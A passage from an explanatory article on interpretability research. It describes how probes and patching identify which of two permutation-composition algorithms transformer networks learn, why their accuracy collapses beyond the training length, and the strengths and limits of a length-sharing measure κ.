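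Another test used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal values. Some probes read the objects' order, and others read whether the number of swaps was odd or even. In parity-associative networks, probes could read whether the number was odd or even in early layers, well before they could read the order. Patching and probing always identified a given network as the same type. Of the two types, only the parity-associative networks had attention heads that picked out rearrangements with an odd number of swaps.

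Even with the same starting model, the order of the training examples could determine which algorithm it learned. As with sorting, the researchers could influence the result, here by training the network on a preparatory task. Networks first trained to predict parity (odd or even) learned the parity-associative algorithm, while a different preparatory task led to the associative one.

This is much more specific than a test score, but it didn't identify a rule that worked at every length. The associative networks were usually more accurate on longer sequences, but the accuracy of both types fell steeply soon after the training length. Depth alone doesn't explain the drop, because Pythia-160M's 12 layers are enough in principle for an associative network to combine 4,096 rearrangements. Apparently, a network can use a method that extends to longer inputs but carry it out in a way that fails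 on them.

Li and colleagues describe their internal signs as necessary but not sufficient, so a network that shows the signs of one algorithm could be doing something more complicated. The approach also depends on which candidate algorithms are tested. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm, so a search limited to published ideas would have missed it.

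### Measuring what lengths share

The sharing factor κ from *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* is high when training at one length helps at others, so it can indicate indirectly, without tests on long inputs, whether the learned rule depends on length. The transformers had a low κ and stayed close to chance at twice the training length in every setting, even with the largest available training sets. Their highest score was 0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LSTMs shared the most between lengths when they gave the running total after each number, and in that format they scored 1.00 on addition modulo 5.

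But κ takes a lot of computation to measure and gives little information about any individual network. To find the smallest sufficient training set, the researchers tried up to 20 sizes, with up to 15 networks at each size (three learning rates and five seeds). The whole study took more than 200,000 training runs. The researchers counted a size as sufficient if even one network succeeded, so κ describes the best runs and doesn't measure how often the others fail. It is useful for choosing an architecture or a format before training, but it can't be used to identify which rule a finished network has learned when the same data and architecture can produce either rule, as in the sorting experiment.
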